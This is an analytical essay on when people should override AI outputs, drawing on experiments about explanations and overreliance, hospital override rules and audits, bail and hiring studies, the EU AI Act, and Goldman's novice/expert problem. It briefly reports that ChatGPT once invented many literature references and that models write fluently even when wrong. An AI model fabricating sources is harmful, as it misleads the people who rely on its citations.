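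Buijsman reports that when the researchers said a model was 95% accurate, people agreed with it 81% of the time. When they said 60%, people agreed 75% of the time, so a 35-point difference in stated accuracy changed agreement by only 6 points. Halfway through, people got feedback on how the model had done. Agreement then settled at about 75% for a model that had been right 55% of the time and 80–85% for one that had been right 80% of the time. For a model that had made no mistakes, it settled at 85–90%, which means people still rejected at least a tenth of its outputs.

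These figures probably overstate how far people followed the models, since people sometimes agree with a system because they had already reached the same answer. Cases where the two disagree are better evidence of whether people follow a system. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements, even though the researchers paid them for correct answers. Buijsman gives their accuracy as 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it.

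That result is surprising given how often people switched. When a person and the system disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. So if people were right on 55.5% of reviews at first, the system must have been right in more of the disagreements than they were, by a margin equal to 30.5% of all reviews. Someone who switched to the system's answer in a random 28% of disagreements would have gained 0.28 × 30.5, or about 8.5 points, and reached 64%. Either people switched in the wrong cases, or the group with the system started from a lower accuracy, or the two figures aren't comparable. In any case, people gave a strong record much less weight than it deserved.

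Chu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on fake reviews with a different result. People working alone were right 51% of the time, while the model was right 87% of the time. People did best when they saw the model's prediction and accuracy without an explanation. If people do little better than chance and the system is much more accurate, an explanation has to be very informative for them to do better by using it than by simply deferring to the system.

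According to Buijsman, one reason people resist AI advice is that they overestimate their own ability. He et al. (2023) found that participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly with the accuracy of the AI system helping them, which researchers have linked to this overestimation. But in a financial game, Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that knowing advice came from an AI system led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment.

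### Whether people reject the wrong answers

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the physician's case. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from short case descriptions that included chest X-rays. An AI model rated each patient's likelihood of pneumonia, of heart failure and of chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, and 231 did not.

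The clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but they didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

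Clinicians who ignored the biased models would have stayed at about 73%, so many must have followed wrong outputs even though the heatmaps gave them a reason for doubt. This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard. However, the warning was less obvious than a bright text marker, because bones belong on a chest X-ray and clinicians had to work out that the model was using them to estimate age. The published summaries don't give separate rejection rates for right and wrong outputs, so readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

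*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) does report enough to calculate one. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, and half of the participants also saw written explanations. Three car experts had set the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

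| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 40.0% | 30.1% | 1.3 |
| With explanations | 37.7% | 25.4% | 1.5 |

Both ratios are far below the 3 that people needed for overriding to improve their accuracy. Across the whole experiment, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, but the four groups were right only 62% to 67% of the time.

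The small rise from 1.3 to 1.5 isn't good evidence that explanations helped people spot errors. Mishra and colleagues tested whether explanations affected acceptance differently when the advice was right and when it was wrong, and found no detectable difference. Explanations did raise overall accuracy by about 3 points, because people accepted more advice from a system that was usually right. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 5 percentage points more of all advice, good or bad. With a 75% accurate system, accuracy rises by

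0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points.

With a 50% accurate system, the gain is zero. A higher score with explanations therefore doesn't show that anyone caught more errors.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some people two extra verdicts, one from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. The advice was right on 75% of listings whether or not these verdicts agreed. But when people could see that the verdicts agreed, they overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were hidden. Seeing a disagreement made almost no difference. People seem to have treated the verdicts as independent confirmation, although they came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

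Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested 136 people with a system that answered questions about a text and was wrong half the time. Performance didn't differ significantly between types of explanation, but people who trusted the system less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally did better. People rated explanations of right answers as more helpful and higher in quality than explanations of wrong ones, so they might be able to use explanations to spot errors. But they could also look for the answer in the text, and an explanation may seem worse once the reader knows that the answer is wrong.

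Reviews that combine many studies support this picture. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. People can fall short of that standard and still benefit from AI help. Another meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved performance, but that people did no better with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. Pafla and colleagues describe what appears to be the same analysis, which found only nine suitable studies among hundreds. An average over so few studies could hide large differences between tasks and types of explanation. The average also measures overall performance, so it can't show whether explanations helped people reject more wrong answers.

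### When an explanation makes errors easy to see

People catch more errors when an explanation gives them a quick way to check the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI system. The system suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80% of the time. The usual explanation highlighted a path through the maze, and when the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

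The highlighted path noticeably reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted in the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, but not in small or medium ones. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, and following a highlighted line is much easier. When the system instead described the path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

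In the most striking version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version were shown about three wrong answers each, or 45 altogether, and accepted none of them. With so few answers, the true rate of acceptance could still be as high as about 7%, or higher if some people are more careless than others.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Their results support this, but in their mazes the highlighted path also crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who saw the crossing could reject the answer without knowing the system's record. An odd heatmap is a much weaker sign of error, and it doesn't make the diagnosis easier to check, because the physician still has to examine the lungs. A rationale that gives the exact location of a shadow is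 more like the highlighted path.

A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Mishra and colleagues describe, suggests that people can also use contradictions in written explanations. Inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced reliance specifically on incorrect outputs, as a good warning should. People can see a contradiction without expert knowledge. Whether it is enough to justify overriding the system depends on how often the system also contradicts itself when it is right.

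Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors. People seemed to focus on the model's reasoning and neglect the case itself.

Making people think harder has mixed effects too. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which interventions such as a waiting period before the explanation led people to accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a second opinion that disagreed with the system made people rely on the system less, whether or not it was correct. In both cases people became more cautious, but not necessarily better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

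According to Mishra and colleagues, the interventions that have improved this ability showed people how likely the advice was to be correct, how uncertain the system was, or where it tended to succeed and fail. An explanation may therefore be more useful with a note on how often outputs with similar explanations have been wrong.

### What lay participants can't show about experts

Researchers often choose tasks such as mazes and cooking videos because anyone can do them. These tasks can show how people respond to effort, rewards and obvious mistakes, but not whether a radiologist would recognise that a highlighted area has nothing to do with pneumonia, or would wrongly dismiss a sign she hadn't learned to look for.

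Knowing the subject seems to help somewhat, even among amateurs. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. The researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so the results don't show how often they would have caught the errors.

Studies of professionals are less encouraging. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial followed biased models despite their training. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so extra time or practice may explain part of the improvement.

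Experience can make people worse at using an accurate system. Buijsman describes a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the less accurate system but worse with the more accurate one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more likely to think independently, which lowers accuracy when the system is usually right. The study concerned a system's recommendations, so it doesn't show how the recruiters would have responded to an odd explanation.

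Experts also work under different conditions. A physician has far more at stake than 50 cents, and the maze results suggest she would check more carefully. But she may also have a queue of patients, which leaves less time for each check. Most of these experiments also asked people for a final answer on the spot, whereas a physician who finds a heatmap odd can order a CT scan. A mistaken doubt that would have led a participant to a wrong answer may therefore lead only to an extra test.

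A good medical system also makes errors much less often than the systems in the experiments on videos, mazes and cars, which were wrong in a fifth or a quarter of cases. If a system is 95% accurate, a participant who sees 16 random cases has a 44% chance of seeing no errors. To measure how well radiologists catch its mistakes, researchers would need about 1,000 films to include 50 mistakes. They could use fewer films by adding extra errors, but the radiologists might then become more suspicious than they are at work.

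## Setting a rule for overrides and testing it

So far the physician has had to decide about one film, but her hospital needs a rule for what all its physicians may do when an explanation counts against an output. Over thousands of cases, it can test whether the rule works.

### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is never to override. If the system is 95% accurate, the hospital's decisions will be too, whatever the physicians think of the heatmaps. It is hard to improve on this rule when users can't reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones, and in most laboratory experiments they couldn't. But the hospital then accepts even errors that anyone could have caught. It may also lose an early warning of problems, since physicians who can't act on a doubt have little reason to report it.

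A hospital could instead allow overrides only on grounds it has listed in advance. One ground might be an important fact that the system didn't have, such as smoke inhalation. An odd heatmap would be listed only if the hospital had shown that such heatmaps exceed the break-even ratio. A list rules out hunches, and the hospital can test each ground separately. However, nobody can list every way a system might fail, and a confident physician may stretch a ground to fit her case.

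Under a third rule, physicians send flagged cases for a second check, such as a CT scan or a reading by a radiologist who hasn't seen the system's report. The hospital can then act on signs of error that are too weak to justify an override. The second check adds cost and delay, and the rule doesn't help where no better test exists.

A hospital with a good second test should probably start by combining the last two rules. Physicians could override the system on the listed grounds and order the second test when they have serious doubts for any other reason.

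### When professionals overrode accurate tools

Studies of working professionals give good reason to limit how freely people can override a system. For example, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

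The researchers then compared 445 managers, who made 91,000 hires with the test in place. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed for 6% to 7% less time.

To check whether those managers just had weak green applicants to choose from, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, though this estimate is imprecise. When managers had hired a red first, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the red, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. They also found no sign that exceptions brought in much more productive workers.

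The study wasn't a randomised experiment. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicants turned down an offer. The researchers warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would be a mistake for managers who have useful private information.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a similar pattern among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. A judge might override it because she wants to release fewer people, which doesn't make her a worse predictor, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested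 again if she had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

Judges' overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The 90% figure is the same in the journal version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They used the algorithm's inputs much as their colleagues did, but seemed to make better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

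This city already had something like a list of grounds. Before the judge saw a case, a pretrial officer could recommend an override in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval, and could note aggravating factors that the algorithm didn't consider. Such a factor was a particularly strong predictor of misconduct, and the less accurate judges gave it too little weight. So a short list of tested grounds might have helped those judges more than free discretion did.

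Radiologists also struggle to combine an accurate tool with their own knowledge. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They counted an answer as right if it matched the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

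This is the experiment mentioned earlier in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, did help the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to use the predictions better, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. In a July 2025 editorial, Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, also called for AI and radiologists to have separate roles (summarised by the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA 2025).

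Another experiment with radiologists suggests that AI advice can weaken their use of the knowledge that would justify a good override. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found that clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable if they had no AI prediction, but helped them least in those cases if they saw both. This is another reason for a physician to write down her own reading before seeing the AI's.

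How a system presents its output also affects how often people override it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes evidence from Kentucky, where adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who follows it is easier to excuse if things go wrong. Similarly, a hospital that blames physicians for bad overrides but not for accepting bad outputs will probably see few overrides, even when there are good grounds for them.

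None of these studies tested overrides that rested mainly on explanations. Hiring managers saw a colour and radiologists saw probabilities. Judges saw the risk factors behind each score, which is close to an explanation, but the study didn't measure whether those factors prompted their overrides. The results are a strong warning about discretion in general, but they don't show how well physicians would do if they overrode the AI only after a covering test had confirmed what the heatmap showed. A hospital that allows such overrides has to test how well they work.

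### Auditing the overrides

An audit needs a record that nobody can change afterwards. Before anyone knows the outcome, the physician writes down the system's output, her own answer and her reason for overriding. If she gave her reason later, she could describe a lucky guess as a principled decision. The hospital then determines the correct answers by the same method for overridden and accepted cases. It can check every override and a random sample of the accepted cases.

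Suppose the system is right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, each with two possible answers. Physicians override it in 200 cases, including 150 where it was right. They correct 50 errors and create 150, so 9,400 decisions are right and accuracy falls from 95% to 94%.

The system was right in 150 of the 200 overridden cases (75%) and in 9,350 of the 9,800 accepted ones (95.4%). The physicians did notice something, since the outputs they rejected were more than five times as likely to be wrong as the ones they accepted. That difference doesn't show that the overrides helped, because with two possible answers, overriding improves accuracy only if the system is right in fewer than half of the overridden cases. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in those cases is roughly 68% to 81%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the result.

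The recorded grounds show what to change. Suppose physicians made 40 of the overrides because of a fact the system didn't have, and the system was right in only 6 of those cases. They made the other 160 because of an odd heatmap, and the system was right in 144. The hospital can now compare several rules on the same cases, assuming that a second test would be right on 98% of the films with odd heatmaps:

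| Rule | Right decisions in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Physicians override on either ground | 9,400 |
| Nobody overrides | 9,500 |
| Physicians override only for missing facts | 9,528 |
| The same, with a second test for the 160 odd heatmaps | about 9,541 |

Banning all overrides would have been better than allowing them freely, but it would also have prevented the good ones. Running the second test 160 times adds only about 13 right answers, so whether it is worthwhile depends on its cost.

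Grounds for an override that have come up in only a few cases need the same caution as small subgroups in a track record. If the system was right in half of the cases on some ground, it would still be wrong in all of the first five about 3% of the time. With ten such grounds, the chance that this happens for at least one is about 27%. The hospital should confirm a promising ground on new cases before adding it to the list.

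The same problem arises when a hospital looks for physicians with unusual skill. If 100 physicians each make ten overrides that are no better than coin tosses, about five of the physicians will be right at least eight times. The bail study suggests that real differences in skill exist, but detecting them required many cases and an adjustment for chance.

If there are more than two possible answers, the audit should compare the physician's answer with the system's, because both can be wrong. If one kind of mistake is much worse, the hospital should add up the harm instead of counting errors. The number of overrides is a poor measure of success in either case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants'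 misconduct hardly changed.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from learning which answer was right. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. Firms don't see how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Suppose the hospital's system reports no pneumonia, but the physician overrides it and prescribes antibiotics. If the patient recovers, the drugs may have cured him, or he may never have had pneumonia.

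Leaving out the unknown cases can bias the audit, because they are rarely a random sample. A better first step is to calculate the lowest and highest accuracy the system could have had. Suppose the hospital learns the right answer in 120 of its 200 overridden cases, and the system was right in 80 of them. In the 80 cases where the answer is unknown, the system could have been right every time or never. Its accuracy on overridden cases is therefore between 40% and 80%, so the hospital can't tell whether the overrides helped. When Angelova and colleagues tried this with the bail data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

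They got a much more precise answer because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending the line suggests a rate of 16% if the algorithm released everyone in this group. The researchers repeated this for different score cutoffs and compared each judge with the cutoff that gave the same release rate.

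This assumes that the trend continues among defendants whom even lenient judges detain, and that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires. The results were similar when the researchers drew the trend in other ways, used other definitions of misconduct, or looked at separate groups of defendants.

An easier option for a hospital is to give a CT scan to every patient in an overridden case and to a random sample of the others, whatever their treatment. The scan has to happen before treatment clears the lungs. Where no such test exists, a hospital that assigns films to physicians at random could use the judges' method, though it would need many cases.

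### Whether people know something the system doesn't

People can have useful information even if their overrides do harm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this. Let X be the information available to the algorithm, Y the outcome and Ŷ the person's prediction. If she adds nothing, then once X is known, her prediction is unrelated to the outcome:

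Y ⟂ Ŷ | X.

The test works as follows:

1. Pair up cases that look the same, or nearly the same, to the algorithm.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the person's two predictions.
3. Count the errors after the swaps, and repeat the whole process many times.
4. If the real predictions have fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled ones, the person probably knows something that isn't in X.

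Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors often use a risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days.

By this standard the physicians were right only 55% of the time, mostly because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the physicians' 99%. A cutoff of 7 would have been right 79% of the time but missed more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission.

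Yet the physicians passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it would have added errors. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine facts, we would expect the swap to add errors in about 22. They may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which the score leaves out.

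Passing this test doesn't mean that a hospital should let physicians override the score. Adding the missing facts to the algorithm might work better. The test also doesn't account for any effect of the decision on the outcome, and it doesn't work well for complicated inputs such as X-rays, because no two films are nearly identical. A hospital could instead pair films that the system scored the same. This would show whether physicians add any information to the score, but that information might come from the film itself.

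A heatmap can't help the physician tell apart two cases with identical inputs, but it might help when the cases have the same score and different inputs, because their heatmaps can then differ. To find out whether it does, the hospital would have to compare physicians who see heatmaps with physicians who don't.

Useful information can still be worthless for the decision at hand. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that a second opinion helps only if it might change what someone does. They prove that its value is the average, over everything the second reader might report, of

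(expected payoff of the best action after the report) − (expected payoff of the action already planned).

Suppose the system gives a patient a 10% chance of pneumonia, and that missing pneumonia counts as a loss of 5 and treating needlessly as a loss of 1. The physician should then treat if the chance is above one in six, so without more information she wouldn't. A second reader has a 20% chance of finding something suspicious, which would raise the probability of pneumonia to 30%. Otherwise it would fall to 5%. At 30%, treating has an expected loss of 0.7 and not treating a loss of 1.5, so the finding would save 0.8. The second reading is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the two mistakes were equally bad, she would treat only above 50%, so neither result would change her decision and the reading would be worth nothing.

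Shah and colleagues tested this with a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists. When false alarms counted as five times as bad as missed findings, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision in about 97% of the cases where the radiologist disagreed most strongly with the classifier. A hospital with few second readers should therefore give priority to films where a plausible second reading would change the treatment. An odd heatmap alone is not enough reason to send a film. When many readings could change decisions, ranking cases by the expected value of a reading worked better than sending those the classifier was least sure about. When few could, this ranking did about as well as choosing the cases closest to the treatment threshold.

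### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will limit which rules an organisation can adopt. Under the AI Act's current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to decide in any particular situation not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

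A strict ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with the article, and so would a list of permitted grounds with no exceptions. But the article doesn't call for rejecting outputs because their explanations look odd, and it sets no standard for how accurate overrides have to be. A hospital could more safely use its list as guidance, ask physicians for a written reason when they depart from it, and have doubtful cases checked.

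When a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, the law forbids anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. For systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, which would normally include X-ray software, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

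*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause overreliance. A provider can build an override button and warn physicians not to trust the system too much, but the hospital decides how many films each physician has to read in an hour.

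## Deciding when there is no usable track record

The hospital can audit its overrides because it eventually learns enough of the right answers, but many users can't audit theirs. A physician whose hospital installed its X-ray system last week has no count of the system's errors, and a loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The possible substitutes for a track record depend on why it is missing.

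### Why the record is missing

Outcomes may arrive late or never. A lender with a new system for predicting defaults could wait five years to see how accurate it was. It could also test the system on applications from five years ago, provided they weren't in its training data, or score it on an early sign such as missed payments in the first three months. The early sign has to predict the final outcome, and it may be doubtful that it does. *TastyBench*, for example, tests whether language models can identify good research projects by asking them which papers gather citations fastest, and its developers suspect that citation speed is a flawed proxy. Rejected applicants don't give an early sign, so the lender would have to approve a small random sample of them and see who repays.

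A system may also be new, or so recently updated that its record belongs to an older version. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 more recent models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Many of the changes were improvements. For example, 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake in 2023, while recent models rarely invent any. An old record can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is.

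Results on similar tasks are a weak substitute for a track record. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A staged trial on the user's own cases is better, because each stage supplies a record for the next. The hospital could first run the new system silently, comparing its reports with CT scans while physicians work as before. It could then let the system sort the queue, where a mistake does little harm, and only later let physicians rely on its diagnoses.

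A government might ask a model whether to close its borders because of a new virus, when no set of past cases is much like this one. But people may still be able to check parts of the answer separately, such as a claim about an earlier outbreak or a calculation of how fast cases will double. These checks are worth making even when each part is probably right. If the conclusion needs five such parts and each is independently 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

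The hardest case is a system that is more capable than anyone available to judge it. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. Less capable judges who set the right answers may mark such a system wrong when it is right. This happened with TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes one of its creators, Suvrat Raju, who says that GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties. When the researchers looked into the answers marked wrong, the model maintained that the experts' answers were wrong instead. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several cases, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

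The experts could settle these disputes because it is easier to find a mistake when someone shows you where to look. Less capable judges can often find it too, even when they couldn't have solved the problem themselves. But rechecking only the disputed answers can raise the model's score but never lower it, because nobody revisits the problems where the expert and the model made the same mistake. A fairer procedure would also recheck a random sample of the answers they agreed on.

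### How far three successes go

Suppose the hospital's new system gets its first three films right. If the physician had no idea how good it was, she could start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A system with accuracy p gets three films right with probability p³, so the successes favour the higher accuracies. Averaging over all of them, the chance that it is right on the fourth film is

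∫ p⁴ dp / ∫ p³ dp = (1/5) / (1/4) = 80%,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In general, after s successes in n trials the answer is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

The fourth film now comes with an odd heatmap, of a kind 6 times as common with wrong outputs as with right ones. The odds of error start at 1/4, and the odds rule multiplies them by 6 to give 3/2, so the output is 60% likely to be wrong. When the same heatmap came from a system with a long record of 95% accuracy, the output was only 24% likely to be wrong. The new system would need an unbroken run of five successes before an output with such a heatmap was as likely to be right as wrong, and a run of 18 before the chance of error fell to 24%.

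The 60% depends on her prior. A uniform prior treats 5% accuracy as being as likely as 95% accuracy, which is too pessimistic for a product that has already passed some tests. If similar systems are usually right about 90% of the time, she might start as though she had already seen nine successes and one failure. Three more successes would then bring her estimate of the system's accuracy to 12/13, or 92%, and after she sees the odd heatmap, the chance that the output is wrong would be 33%.

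She can treat an earlier version's record in the same way. If that version was right on 95 of 100 films and she counts each film as a tenth of a film, the record adds 9.5 successes and 0.5 failures to the uniform prior. With the three new successes, the expected accuracy is 13.5/15, or 90%, and given the odd heatmap, the output is 40% likely to be wrong. The weight of a tenth is a guess about how much the update changed.

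The ratio of 6 is also a guess here, because three films are too few to measure it and she has to take it from another system. Since the numbers on both sides are so uncertain, a second test is more useful than a careful calculation.

### Goldman's novice

Users without a record are in much the same position as a layperson who hears two experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how such a novice could be justified in trusting one expert over the other, when she has no opinions on the subject or no confidence in the ones she has. He lists five possible sources of evidence:

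1. The arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rival's.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their past track records.

Goldman thinks the last source, track record, may be the best, but it is unclear how a novice could know how often someone has been right if only an expert can tell which answers are right.

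He answers that a novice may be unable to judge a statement at one time but easily able to at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Anyone in the street there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have a special way of knowing, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

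Goldman adds that many of these questions have a huge number of possible answers, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct one. Someone who guesses has a one in eight chance of getting three yes-or-no questions right, but only a one in 10,000 chance of picking the one medicine that works out of 10,000. Picking the right medicine once can therefore be better evidence than getting a few yes-or-no questions right.

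When the final diagnosis will come late, the physician could ask the new system for predictions she can check soon, such as whether the patient's oxygen level will fall by tomorrow. Accurate predictions wouldn't prove that its diagnoses are right, but repeated errors would be a good reason to doubt them.

The other sources have rough equivalents too. A regulator's approval is a kind of credential. Interests matter when the seller of a system also supplies its test results. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

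*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute on its merits, but is also pessimistic about Goldman's alternative of judging the experts. Goldman calls the novice's situation "often daunting". His account helps a novice know what kind of evidence to look for, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find enough.

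### When the explanation is the only evidence

Suppose a user has none of the last four sources, only the system's written rationale. Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a novice's belief. In the direct way, the novice becomes justified in believing the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In the indirect way, she can't assess the argument, but infers from how the speaker argues that the speaker probably knows the subject. For example, one expert may answer every piece of evidence her rival offers, while the rival never manages to answer hers.

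Checking the stated reasons directly works as well for a machine as for a person. If a rationale cites a blood result and a published guideline, the physician can look up both. If they are as described and together make pneumonia very likely, she has good reason to believe the diagnosis even if the system has never been right before. She doesn't need the rationale to be faithful either, because the reasons support the diagnosis however the system reached it.

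The indirect way is much riskier. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise even in people, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer's point that a speaker's manner is especially untrustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. Language models write quickly and smoothly about almost everything, even when they are wrong, so fluency hardly distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. A user who takes fluency as a sign of competence, as she reasonably might when judging a student, will trust all of the answers more and be no better at spotting the wrong ones.

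To check whether she is responding to the argument or to the prose, she can open a new conversation and ask the same model for the best case for the opposite answer. If that case seems just as strong, the model's ability to persuade her is no evidence of which answer is right.

Flaws in an explanation deserve more attention than its polish. When the rationale gets the patient's age wrong, the physician can spot the error without any expertise in X-rays. Flawed reasoning is often only a weak sign of a wrong answer, but a weak sign matters more when there is no track record to weigh it against. If she starts with a 50% chance that the answer is wrong, and such flaws are twice as common with wrong answers as with right ones, the flaw raises that chance to 67%. For a system with 95% accuracy, the same flaw would raise it only from 5% to about 10%.

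### Why a source can't certify itself
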